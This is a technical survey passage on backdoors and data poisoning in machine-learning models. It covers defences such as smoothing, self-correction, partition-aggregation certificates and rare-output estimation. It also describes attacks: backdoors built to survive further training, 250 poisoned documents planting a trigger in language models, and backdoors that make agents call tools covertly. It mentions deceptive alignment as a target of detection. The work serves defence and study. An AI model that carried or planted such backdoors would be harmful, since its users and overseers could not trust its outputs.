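Smoothing can fail even on the corner-pixel backdoor. Suppose the digit network outputs the attacker's label whenever the corner is brighter than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defender uses σ = 0.5. On a clean image, the noise raises the corner above 0.5 about 16% of the time, so p is at most 84% and R is at most 0.5. The trigger changes the image by 1, which is outside this radius. On an image with the trigger, about 84% of the noisy copies have a corner brighter than 0.5, so the smoothed network still outputs the attacker's label. A larger σ wouldn't help, because the corner would still exceed 0.5 in more than half of the noisy copies.

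An attacker who targets one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a company that builds a model to screen tax returns for fraud and secretly includes a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. If the model also approves every return that resembles a favoured person's, the defender's noisy copies of that person's return will all get the same wrong answer. These returns are so rare that approving them hardly changes the model's overall accuracy.

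### A backdoor that survives further training

A client could instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor with far less effort than training from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. An attacker can convert any network into one that computes the same function, is larger by at most a constant factor, has one more layer, and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method.

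Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight alone moves slightly. The converted network is redundant, so moving any single weight does not change its output. For example, a network could store three equal copies of a number and use their median, which stays the same if one copy changes. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever loss function the client chooses, so training never moves the weights.

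The conversion protects the whole network as well as the backdoor, so a client who tried to adapt the model to new data would notice that it learned nothing. The theorem also covers only gradient descent. In the example with three copies, changing two of them at once would change the median. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor already persist without the conversion. They leave open how far backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can persist. Persistence gives no protection against averaging over noisy copies of the input, since that defence doesn't change the weights.

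### Querying the model only at random inputs

Noisy copies of x* all lie near x*, where the attacker may have tampered with every output. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at inputs that are each distributed like an ordinary draw from D, so the model's average accuracy applies to them. They then calculate the label of x* from the outputs. This idea, called self-correction, comes from work in the 1980s on programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

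Take inputs of n bits, all equally likely, and suppose that the true label h(x) is the sum of certain fixed bits of x, counted as 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Write x + r for the string obtained by adding x and r bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Then

h(x + r) + h(r) = h(x),

because every bit of r appears twice and cancels. To find the label of x*, the defender draws a random string r, queries f′ at x* + r and at r, and adds the two answers. The defender repeats this with fresh strings and takes the majority result.

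For example, let h add up the first, third and fourth bits of a four-bit input, modulo 2. If x* = 1011 and r = 0110, then x* + r = 1101. The correct answers h(1101) = 0 and h(0110) = 1 add up to 1, which is the correct label of 1011. The defender has found this label without running the model on 1011, so it doesn't matter whether that input is a trigger.

The attacker can choose x* but has no control over the queries, because x* + r is uniformly random whenever r is. Suppose f′ is wrong on 1% of inputs. Each query then gets a wrong answer with probability 1%, and the sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. After 25 rounds, the majority is wrong with probability below 1 in 10^15.

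The defender in this example needs 50 queries for any n, whereas learning and voting needs enough examples to learn the whole function. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this kind of function from random examples alone if some of the labels are wrong. The suspect model is therefore useful to the defender even though it may contain a backdoor.

### Linear and polynomial functions of real numbers

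When the inputs are lists of n real numbers from a bounded region, x* − r can fall outside the region, where the attacker may have set any output. The defender instead draws two points on a line with x*, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. If the true function is linear, its values change at a constant rate along this line. The defender therefore estimates the value at x* by extending a straight line through the model's outputs at the two points, repeats this with other lines through x*, and takes the median of the estimates.

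The extension magnifies small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half the volume lies within 0.7% of the surface. If x* is at the centre, the two points might be at distances 0.98 and 0.99 from it. If each output is off by up to e, the value at the centre can be off by up to (0.98 + 0.99)/0.01 = 197 times e.

In general, suppose f′ is within δ/(20n) of the true label on all but a small share of inputs, and some linear function is just as close to the true labels. Then the defender's output is within δ of the canonical value for every x*, except with negligible probability. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires at least on the order of n examples.

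The accuracy requirement is strict. Suppose a model predicts house prices from 100 attributes and the defender wants an answer within £1,000. For nearly all houses, the model must then be within 50p of the true price, and the true price must be within 50p of a linear formula's prediction. The attacker can still control the result within the £1,000 margin, so they could raise the valuation of a chosen house by several hundred pounds.

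Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove this bias when the true labels are a linear function plus independent random noise. The defender compares the model's outputs with the correct labels on some examples, estimates the systematic error the attacker introduced and subtracts it. The corrected output is right on average for every x*, though the attacker can still affect how much it varies. Errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

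The method extends to polynomials. Along a line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in one variable, which d + 1 points determine. Alam and Saalmann describe the version for finite number systems, such as arithmetic modulo a prime, where answers are either exactly right or wrong, so there are no small errors to magnify. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are right at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the result more reliable. With real numbers, however, errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d. For n = 100 and d = 3 this is about 700 million, so the model would have to be almost perfectly accurate on most inputs.

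### Rebuilding the whole model

A local mitigator has to run again for every input, while a global mitigator runs once and produces a clean model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct a global one for functions of n bits, written as +1 and −1, with all inputs equally likely. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen set of bits. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

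½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum is at least τ in absolute value. The majority of three bits is ½-heavy, even if the input contains a thousand other bits that don't affect the output.

The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to list the parities that have a large weight in f′. Suppose that f′ and some τ-heavy function h are both close enough to the true labels. Then each weight in f′ differs from the corresponding weight in h by at most τ/3. Every parity in h therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in f′, while every other parity has at most τ/3. This gap lets the algorithm find exactly the parities in h. Any sufficiently accurate model would produce the same list, so the attacker cannot add or remove a parity. The defender keeps only this list from f′ and estimates new weights from clean examples.

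The τ-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. With n = 1,024 input bits, trees of depth 10 are 1/512-heavy. The known algorithm for learning them from examples takes a number of steps that grows like n^(log n), which is about 10^30 here. The number of labelled examples the mitigator needs grows roughly like n⁴, which is about 10^12. That is far smaller, but a trillion examples would still be hard to collect.

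The theorem also requires the error rate of f′ to be at most (τ/12)², which for these trees is about 1 in 38 million. By the rule for clean test runs, the defender would have to test f′ on about 113 million labelled examples and see no errors to confirm this with 95% confidence. If the attacker's model were slightly less accurate than the theorem requires, the guarantee would not apply.

### How the rules differ from the random-trigger game

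Unlike the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, the mitigators here have only black-box access, so obfuscating the weights doesn't help the attacker against them.

Mitigation also involves no exact original function. The true labels may be noisy, and many different models may be equally accurate.

The required accuracy is an average over D, so the repaired model may be wrong on x* as long as the attacker did not cause the mistake. If an honestly trained tax model misjudges 10% of returns, a repaired one may do the same, and some fraudulent returns will pass. But the company that supplied the model can't sell a service that chooses which ones pass. This would help little if the output were catastrophic, because the harm is the same whether or not an attacker planned it.

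In the mitigation game, nature picks D and the attacker can pick the trigger x*, whereas in the random-trigger game the attacker picks D and the trigger is drawn at random. The mitigation guarantee therefore covers triggers the attacker chooses, such as a password or a specially prepared loan application, which the random-trigger game does not. But it requires the defender to know something about the structure of D.

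Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable with black-box access. The attacker might supply an honest model, and mitigation would then amount to learning the true labels using queries. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman showing that, for a method that must work for every D, queries give essentially no advantage over random examples. Reading the weights might help a defender in some cases, but the impossibility theorem for obfuscated circuits limits how much it could help.

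### When mitigation and detection are equivalent

A defender with a good mitigator could try to use it as a runtime detector by flagging any input that it labels differently from the model. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, examine when this works in a game where the attacker acts only at inference time. An honest trainer trains a model f on K labelled examples. The attacker then studies f and submits an input. In defence by detection, the defender wins if f is correct on this input or the defender flags it. In defence by mitigation, the defender may give a different answer from f's, and wins if this answer is correct or the defender flags the input. Neither defence may flag more than a few ordinary inputs.

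For classification, where each input has one correct label, a defender can efficiently turn a detector into a mitigator and vice versa. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns f's answer together with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender flags an input if the mitigator flags it or gives a different answer from f. When f is wrong and the mitigator is right, their answers must differ, so the defender catches the error. On ordinary inputs both are usually right, so they agree.

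This equivalence concerns runtime detection, so it does not make static detection possible. A defender with a mitigator but no suspect input would still have to find an input on which the mitigator and the supplied model disagree. Gluch and Goldwasser also caution that the equivalence may not hold when the trainer is the attacker, as in a backdoor game. One difficulty is that the canonical label for x* can be wrong, so a disagreement may mean that the supplied model was right.

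The comparison fails when an input has many correct outputs. Two language models can write different but equally good answers to the same question, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, there is a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

In this task, questions have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level k is also a question at level k + √k or above. Learning to answer questions at level k takes roughly k training examples. The attacker gives the model a question, submits the model's answer as the next question, and repeats this until the model fails. For K = 1,000,000, the questions reach level K in about 2,000 rounds.

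Half of the ordinary questions are encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker can encrypt a question that is too hard for the model so that it looks like any other, and a detector would have to flag ordinary questions to catch it. The mitigator doesn't need to know whether the question is too hard. It draws about √K fresh examples, 1,000 here, and produces a valid answer by calculating directly on the encrypted data, which this form of encryption allows. The trainer could draw these examples in advance, as long as f does not use them and the attacker does not see them.

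Gluch and Goldwasser designed this task to separate the two defences, and it does not resemble anything people use language models for. They connect the result to the practice of spending more computation on each answer to make a model more robust. However, in a variant of the task where computing time is the limited resource, the defence computes its answers without using the trained model, so this variant gives little direct support to the idea that reasoning for longer makes a model safer.

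### The distance from trained networks

The theorems on repairing backdoored models cover linear functions, polynomials and sums of a few heavy parities, with inputs spread evenly over a simple region. They don't cover networks that recognise photographs, because photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and nobody has shown that their labels are close to a low-degree polynomial.

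Self-correction also needs a way to turn one input into several random ones whose labels together determine the label of the first. For sums of bits, adding a random string does this. Adding random pixels to a photograph of a dog produces an image unlike any the network saw in training, so the network's answer doesn't help determine the photograph's label. The defender would need a way to turn the photograph into other realistic photographs, chosen almost independently of the original, and a rule for combining their labels.

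Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues see their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems. Alam and Saalmann list three open questions: what structure mitigation requires, whether a defender could combine smoothing with self-correction, and whether natural language has any useful self-correcting structure.

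## When the attacker can only alter the training data

In most of the games so far, the attacker hands the defender a finished model. Developers who train their own models avoid that threat, but they often take their data from strangers, for example from web pages that anyone can edit. In the poisoning game, the defender does the training and the attacker can only tamper with a limited number of training examples:

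1. The defender fixes a training procedure, which turns any training set into a classifier.
2. The attacker, who knows this procedure and the clean training set T, picks an input x, which may carry a trigger.
3. The attacker inserts or removes at most ρ examples, which turns T into an altered set U.
4. The defender trains on U, without having seen T, and classifies x.

The defender wins if x gets the same label as it would have got from a model trained on T.

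In the random-trigger game, the random draw of the trigger breaks the symmetry between f and f*. The two data sets here are just as interchangeable, since T is within ρ changes of U whenever U is within ρ changes of T. But the attacker can no longer choose f* directly. The attacker can only obtain backdoored functions that the defender's own procedure produces from data sets close to T, and the defender can look for a procedure whose outputs on those data sets all give x the same label. The limit on the number of changes therefore gives the defender an advantage, as the random trigger does in the other game. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the whole training set and obtain almost any model.

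### Splitting, training and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a procedure of this kind:

1. Assign each example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with the examples sorted and the random seed fixed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
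3. Let the k models vote on x and output the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.
4. Calculate the certificate from the gap between the top two labels.

If the rule depended on an example's position in the list, one insertion at the front could move all the others to different parts. Because it depends only on the example itself, each insertion or removal changes one part and so at most one model. If that model switches from the winning label to the runner-up, the gap shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the label therefore survives

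ρ(x) = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

insertions or removals. A rival label that would win a tie counts as having one extra vote.

Suppose k = 1,000 and the models cast 700 votes for one label, 200 for another and 100 for the rest. With 250 changes, the attacker can at worst tie the top two labels at 450 votes each. Ties go to the lower-numbered label, so the certificate is (700 − 200)/2 = 250 changes if the original label has the lower number, and 249 if the runner-up does. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in another part, so a certificate of 250 changes covers 125 altered examples. The certificate cannot exceed k/2 changes, even when the vote is unanimous.

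The defender has only U, but the formula holds for any training set, so the defender can apply it to the votes of models trained on U. If the result is 250, every data set within 250 changes of U leads to the same label, and T is one of them if the attacker made at most 250 changes. A wide gap in the votes is not evidence that the attacker kept to this limit, because an attacker who inserted 900 poisoned examples might have won 900 votes with them.

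### What this guarantees for an input with a trigger

Each certificate applies to one input. Suppose somebody submits a handwritten 1 with the bright corner pixel, and the models vote 700 to 200 for "1" over "5". If the attacker made at most 249 changes, models trained on the clean data would also have output "1". The defender has to calculate this limit from the votes on the image with the pixel, because the votes on the same image without it may differ.

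The guarantee is only that poisoning did not change the answer, which may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that a defence against backdoors must assume the trigger does not already work on models trained on clean data.

Some triggers arise without any tampering. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier answer "tennis ball", even though it was trained on an unaltered version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A voting ensemble might make the same mistake by a wide margin, and its certificate would then be large and correct but of no use to the defender.

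Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a backdoor that resembles a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else shifted the model's prediction towards "cat". An unaltered dataset could also contain many cats in hats, so a defender with only the data cannot tell whether the hats are an attack. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from natural features.

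Every defence therefore makes such an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. For instance, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so an attacker could use a larger one, such as a hat. Deep partition aggregation assumes that each feature a model needs for good accuracy appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real data sets, where many useful features appear in only a few examples.

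One proposed defence assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is measured by how much one more training example of it changes the model's output on inputs with that feature. The defence removes the examples that carry the strongest feature. The justification given for the assumption is that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's. But on a clean data set the strongest feature is a natural one, and removing its examples could make the model worse.

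### What the splitting costs

Each model sees only one part of the data, so more parts mean weaker models. Levine and Feizi report these results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB):

| Data set | Parts | Images per part, about | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
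| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The median certificate is the largest number of insertions and removals for which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified. On the digits it reaches 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it is only nine images out of 50,000, and achieving even that reduces accuracy to 70%, from about 90% with ordinary training. Using more parts raises the ceiling of k/2, but on CIFAR-10 it weakens the models so much that the vote gap shrinks faster than the ceiling rises.

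The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can only change labels, because all the models can learn from the whole set of unlabelled images and only the labels have to be split. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 is 89.0% accurate and the median certificate is 392 changed labels. However, this version assumes that the attacker can't alter the images, so it does not cover backdoors that need a new pattern, such as a bright pixel, in the training data.

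*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each part of the data in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n examples to learn, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into about N/n parts would come within a constant factor of that limit, provided the base models learn as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is true, certificates for photographs are small mostly because a network needs many photographs to learn, and a better voting scheme would not help much.

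### The smallest error a learner can guarantee

Hanneke and colleagues, whose proof Christiano and colleagues adapted for learning and voting, determine how well any learner can do in a similar game. The attacker may replace a share η of the training examples and knows which test input x the learner will face. The test input is a random draw from D. The learner's error is the probability that some permitted replacement makes it mislabel x. If a function in a class of VC dimension d fits the true labels perfectly, the smallest error that a learner can guarantee is

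Θ(d·η).

This bound has the same form as the Θ(d·ε) bound in the random-trigger game. A deterministic learner achieves it, so it holds even if the attacker can predict everything the learner does. Private random numbers would improve it by at most a constant factor.

The guarantee is weaker when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. If the best function is wrong on a share OPT of inputs, Hanneke and colleagues achieve an error of at most a constant times OPT, plus a term of order d·η. They also show that the constant cannot be 1, since for every deterministic learner there is a class of two functions, and a distribution, on which the attacker can force an error of at least twice OPT. In such a case, if the best function is wrong on 5% of inputs, poisoning could raise the learner's error to at least 10%.

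If the attacker replaces m of n examples, η = m/n, so the error in the first case is of order d·m/n. With d = 100 and 250 replaced examples, d·η is 2.5% for a million training examples and 0.025% for a hundred million. An ideal learner can therefore reduce the error from a fixed number of poisoned examples by collecting more clean ones.

### Certificates from 2026

The vote-gap formula assumes the worst case, in which one changed example is enough to turn a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 2. The attacker has to turn at least three of them, so the vote-gap formula certifies the prediction against two changed labels. If turning any one model takes at least 40 changes, the attacker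 needs at least 120, and the certificate rises to 119. On CIFAR-10, using this calculation with the training data split into ten parts certified a median of up to 26.5% more changed labels than using the vote-gap formula alone with 1,000 parts. The method covers only changes to labels, and the calculation for each model is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Another line of work lets the attacker change the test input as well. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) requires that a clean image and its triggered version get the same label, even if the attacker has also made up to R changes to the training data. This is the guarantee one would want against the corner pixel. One way to obtain it is to combine the k models with random noise on the input, as in randomised smoothing. Let δ be the most by which the trigger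 can change the probability of any outcome once the noise has been added. A label's share of the vote can then change by at most

R/k + (1 − R/k)·δ.

At most a fraction R/k of the models have been tampered with, and only the trigger can change the answers of the rest. With no trigger, δ is zero and the formula gives the earlier certificate of about 250 changes for a vote of 70% to 20% among 1,000 models. If the trigger is a quarter of the noise scale, δ is about 0.1, and the same vote, now averaged over noisy copies of the input, certifies 167 changes.

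*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes a method that trains each model on a small random sample of the data instead of a fixed part, and adds noise to the training images. Rose and Oprea tested it on the digits 1 and 7, where the attacker could alter 2% of the training images and also the test image, but no labels. Each alteration could have a size of up to 1, enough to turn one black pixel white. Their method kept a certified accuracy of more than 45%, while an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set had no useful certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. If 2% of about 13,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains two of them on average, whereas the earlier method trains on all 260.

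A certified accuracy of 45% is still low for a task with two classes, because a program that always answered "1" would be immune to every attack and right about half the time. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits.

Researchers have extended splitting and voting beyond images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, assigning each link to a part according to the features of the two items it joins. For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that the defender mainly needs to rule out particular harmful changes to the text. It reports that splitting and voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Unlike the paper's certificates, this measured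 reduction applies only to the attacks tested.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to state an attacker's budget as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large language model that is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that larger models were harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

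The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The pattern was similar when the team poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

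A limit on poisoned documents that is set as a share of the training data can therefore be safe for a small model but unsafe for a large one. The 100 documents that failed to poison the smallest model were about 0.0014% of its data. The same share of the largest model's data is about 2,170 documents, more than eight times as many as the attack needed. A defender should instead estimate how many documents an attacker could plausibly plant and ask for a certificate that covers that number.

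This is consistent with the bound of Hanneke and colleagues, which holds for a specially designed learner and for test inputs drawn from D. The language models were trained with standard methods, and the attacker chose a trigger phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

The vote-gap certificate already gives its guarantee as a number of documents, but using it here would require much smaller models. To cover 250 inserted documents, the defender needs at least 500 models and a unanimous vote. Dividing the largest training set of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) into 500 parts leaves 520 million for each. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. However, if the number of documents an attacker can plant stays the same as data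 sets grow, the number of parts can also stay the same, and each model gets more data. The certificate's assumption that a single document can corrupt a model is also pessimistic, since 100 were too few in these experiments.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make AI agents use software tools without the user's knowledge, also finds that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But none of its attacks succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues also trained some poisoned models further on clean text, which slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number of poisoned examples needed might be different for much larger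 models.

### Games solved for an equilibrium

Other papers on poisoning use "game" in the economist's sense. They list each side's options, assign payoffs and look for an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), attacking and defending both have a cost, so leaving the model undefended can be an equilibrium if the defence costs more than the damage it prevents. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) finds an approximate equilibrium in which the defender's penalties make it unprofitable for attackers to poison their data fully. Such results can help a defender decide how much to spend, but they are not certificates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025),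 which concerns altered test inputs, calculates an equilibrium on CIFAR-10 in which the model remains 70.53% accurate under attack. This figure is an average over images for the attacks and defences in the payoff table, so the defender can't use it to determine whether a particular image's label is safe or what an attack missing from the table would do. A vote-gap certificate of 250 holds for one particular image against every possible set of 250 insertions and removals, regardless of the attacker's costs.

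## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding one

A certificate against poisoning guarantees that an attacker did not change the model's answer, but the answer may still be catastrophic. Even an honestly trained model can have catastrophic inputs that are too rare for testing to reveal. A defender who cannot find these inputs can try to use the model's weights to estimate how common they are, and then train the model to make them rarer.

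In the estimation game, the defender receives a model M, a catastrophe detector C and an input distribution D, and must estimate

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn at random from D,

with far fewer than 1/p runs of the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. After 10,000 runs, the defender will almost certainly have seen no catastrophe whether p is 10^−10 or 10^−20. At a billion queries a day, the first model would cause a catastrophe about every ten days and the second practically never.

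Relaxed adversarial training can use such estimates when the red team proposes distributions instead of inputs. To catch deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution D that gives a small probability to every input the model could meet in use. C must then mark only outputs so extreme that a harmless model could not produce them by accident.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In this game the input is random, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it can also give a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts at the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such an answer for one fixed request at a time. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always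 chose the most likely next word. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. Their method samples answers from an altered, unsafe version of the model and weights each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original model.

Such an estimate doesn't help a defender look for a backdoor. If the model turns harmful only when the input contains a password, the defender can sample any number of answers to a request that lacks the password and see nothing wrong.

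### Modelling the activations layer by layer

The defender can instead calculate how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network. The Alignment Research Center treats M followed by C as one large network and describes the activations at each layer with a simple distribution. For example, a normal distribution needs only a mean for each unit and a covariance for each pair of units. The defender calculates each layer's distribution from the previous layer's, and the distribution at the last layer gives the probability that C outputs 1.

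Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal numbers, the network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and C outputs 1 if this sum exceeds 4.

1. The ReLU of a standard normal number has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.
2. The sum therefore has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826.
3. The threshold of 4 is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean. If the sum were normally distributed, it would exceed 4 about once in 19,000 inputs.

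This calculation requires no runs of the network, but its estimate is 45 times lower than the true probability of about 1 in 420. The sum isn't normally distributed, because each ReLU removes the negative values and leaves a long tail on the positive side. This skew has little effect on the average output but greatly affects the probability of rare events.

The defender can also describe the activations by features, each of which is active on some share of inputs. In an example from the Center, C fires only if the output is too large in 20 directions at once, and a separate feature, active on 1% of inputs, is responsible for each direction. Multiplying gives (1/100)^20 = 10^−40. This is correct only if the features are independent. In general,

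P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and using P(B) for the second factor ignores whatever A reveals about B. If all 20 features respond to the same unusual kind of input, they may be active together on 1% of inputs, and the estimate is then too low by a factor of 10^38.

Assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. The Center gives the example of a 3-SAT formula with five variables and three clauses. A random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so multiplying gives a probability of (7/8)³, or about 67%, that the whole formula is true. The formula is actually true for 20 of the 32 assignments, or 62.5%, because no assignment makes two of these clauses false at once.

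Going layer by layer also loses track of how the network computed each value. In an example by Thomas Read, the first layer outputs x and h(x), where h is a complicated function that equals 1 on half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. But h is too complicated to capture in the description of the first layer's output, so x and h(x) appear unrelated there. The second layer then seems to compare two independent coin tosses, and the estimated probability that it outputs 1 is 50% instead of 100%.

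Modelling all the layers together might fix this, but the Center sees problems with that too. If the joint distribution includes only activations that some input can produce, the estimated probability of catastrophe is positive only when a catastrophic input exists. Whether one exists may be too hard to determine, even when the sensible estimate would be a 50% chance that one input in the whole space is catastrophic. If the distribution also includes impossible activations, the estimate could be badly wrong for a model that checks its own activations for consistency. The Center therefore suggests tracking summary statistics, such as means and correlations, without requiring that any real distribution has them.

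### Four methods on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared four estimation methods on transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code or English words. An output counted as a catastrophe if the model chose a particular target token as the next one. For each distribution, they selected at most 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured by running the model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) inputs, were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) runs. The measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event of probability 10^−9 happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

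Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution Q that makes the target token more common than it is under D, and weight each success by D(x)/Q(x), the ratio of the input x's probabilities under the two distributions. If Q makes an input 1,000 times as likely as D does, a success on that input counts as 1/1,000. The first method adjusts the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

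The other two methods extrapolate from activations. Quadratic logit decomposition runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the final step. It splits each set of activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, the method can pair any first part with any remainder, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The simpler method, Gaussian logit difference, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

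Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is 0 for an exact estimate and about 1.5 for one that is four times too low or eleven times too high. The average scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
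| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost never produce the target token within the budget. All four methods beat it, but on average both activation methods did worse than both importance sampling methods at every model size. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with a much larger budget, but levelled off while still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption limits it, rather than a shortage of samples.

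They remain interested in activation methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Training a model against importance sampling's estimates therefore amounts to ordinary adversarial training and fails in the same cases. For example, the standard function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as 0. But a defender who treats the bits as random can immediately estimate it as 2^−256.

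Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real defender would not have. Wu and Hilton did this because an estimate of 0 would get an infinite score. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns 0 for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate.

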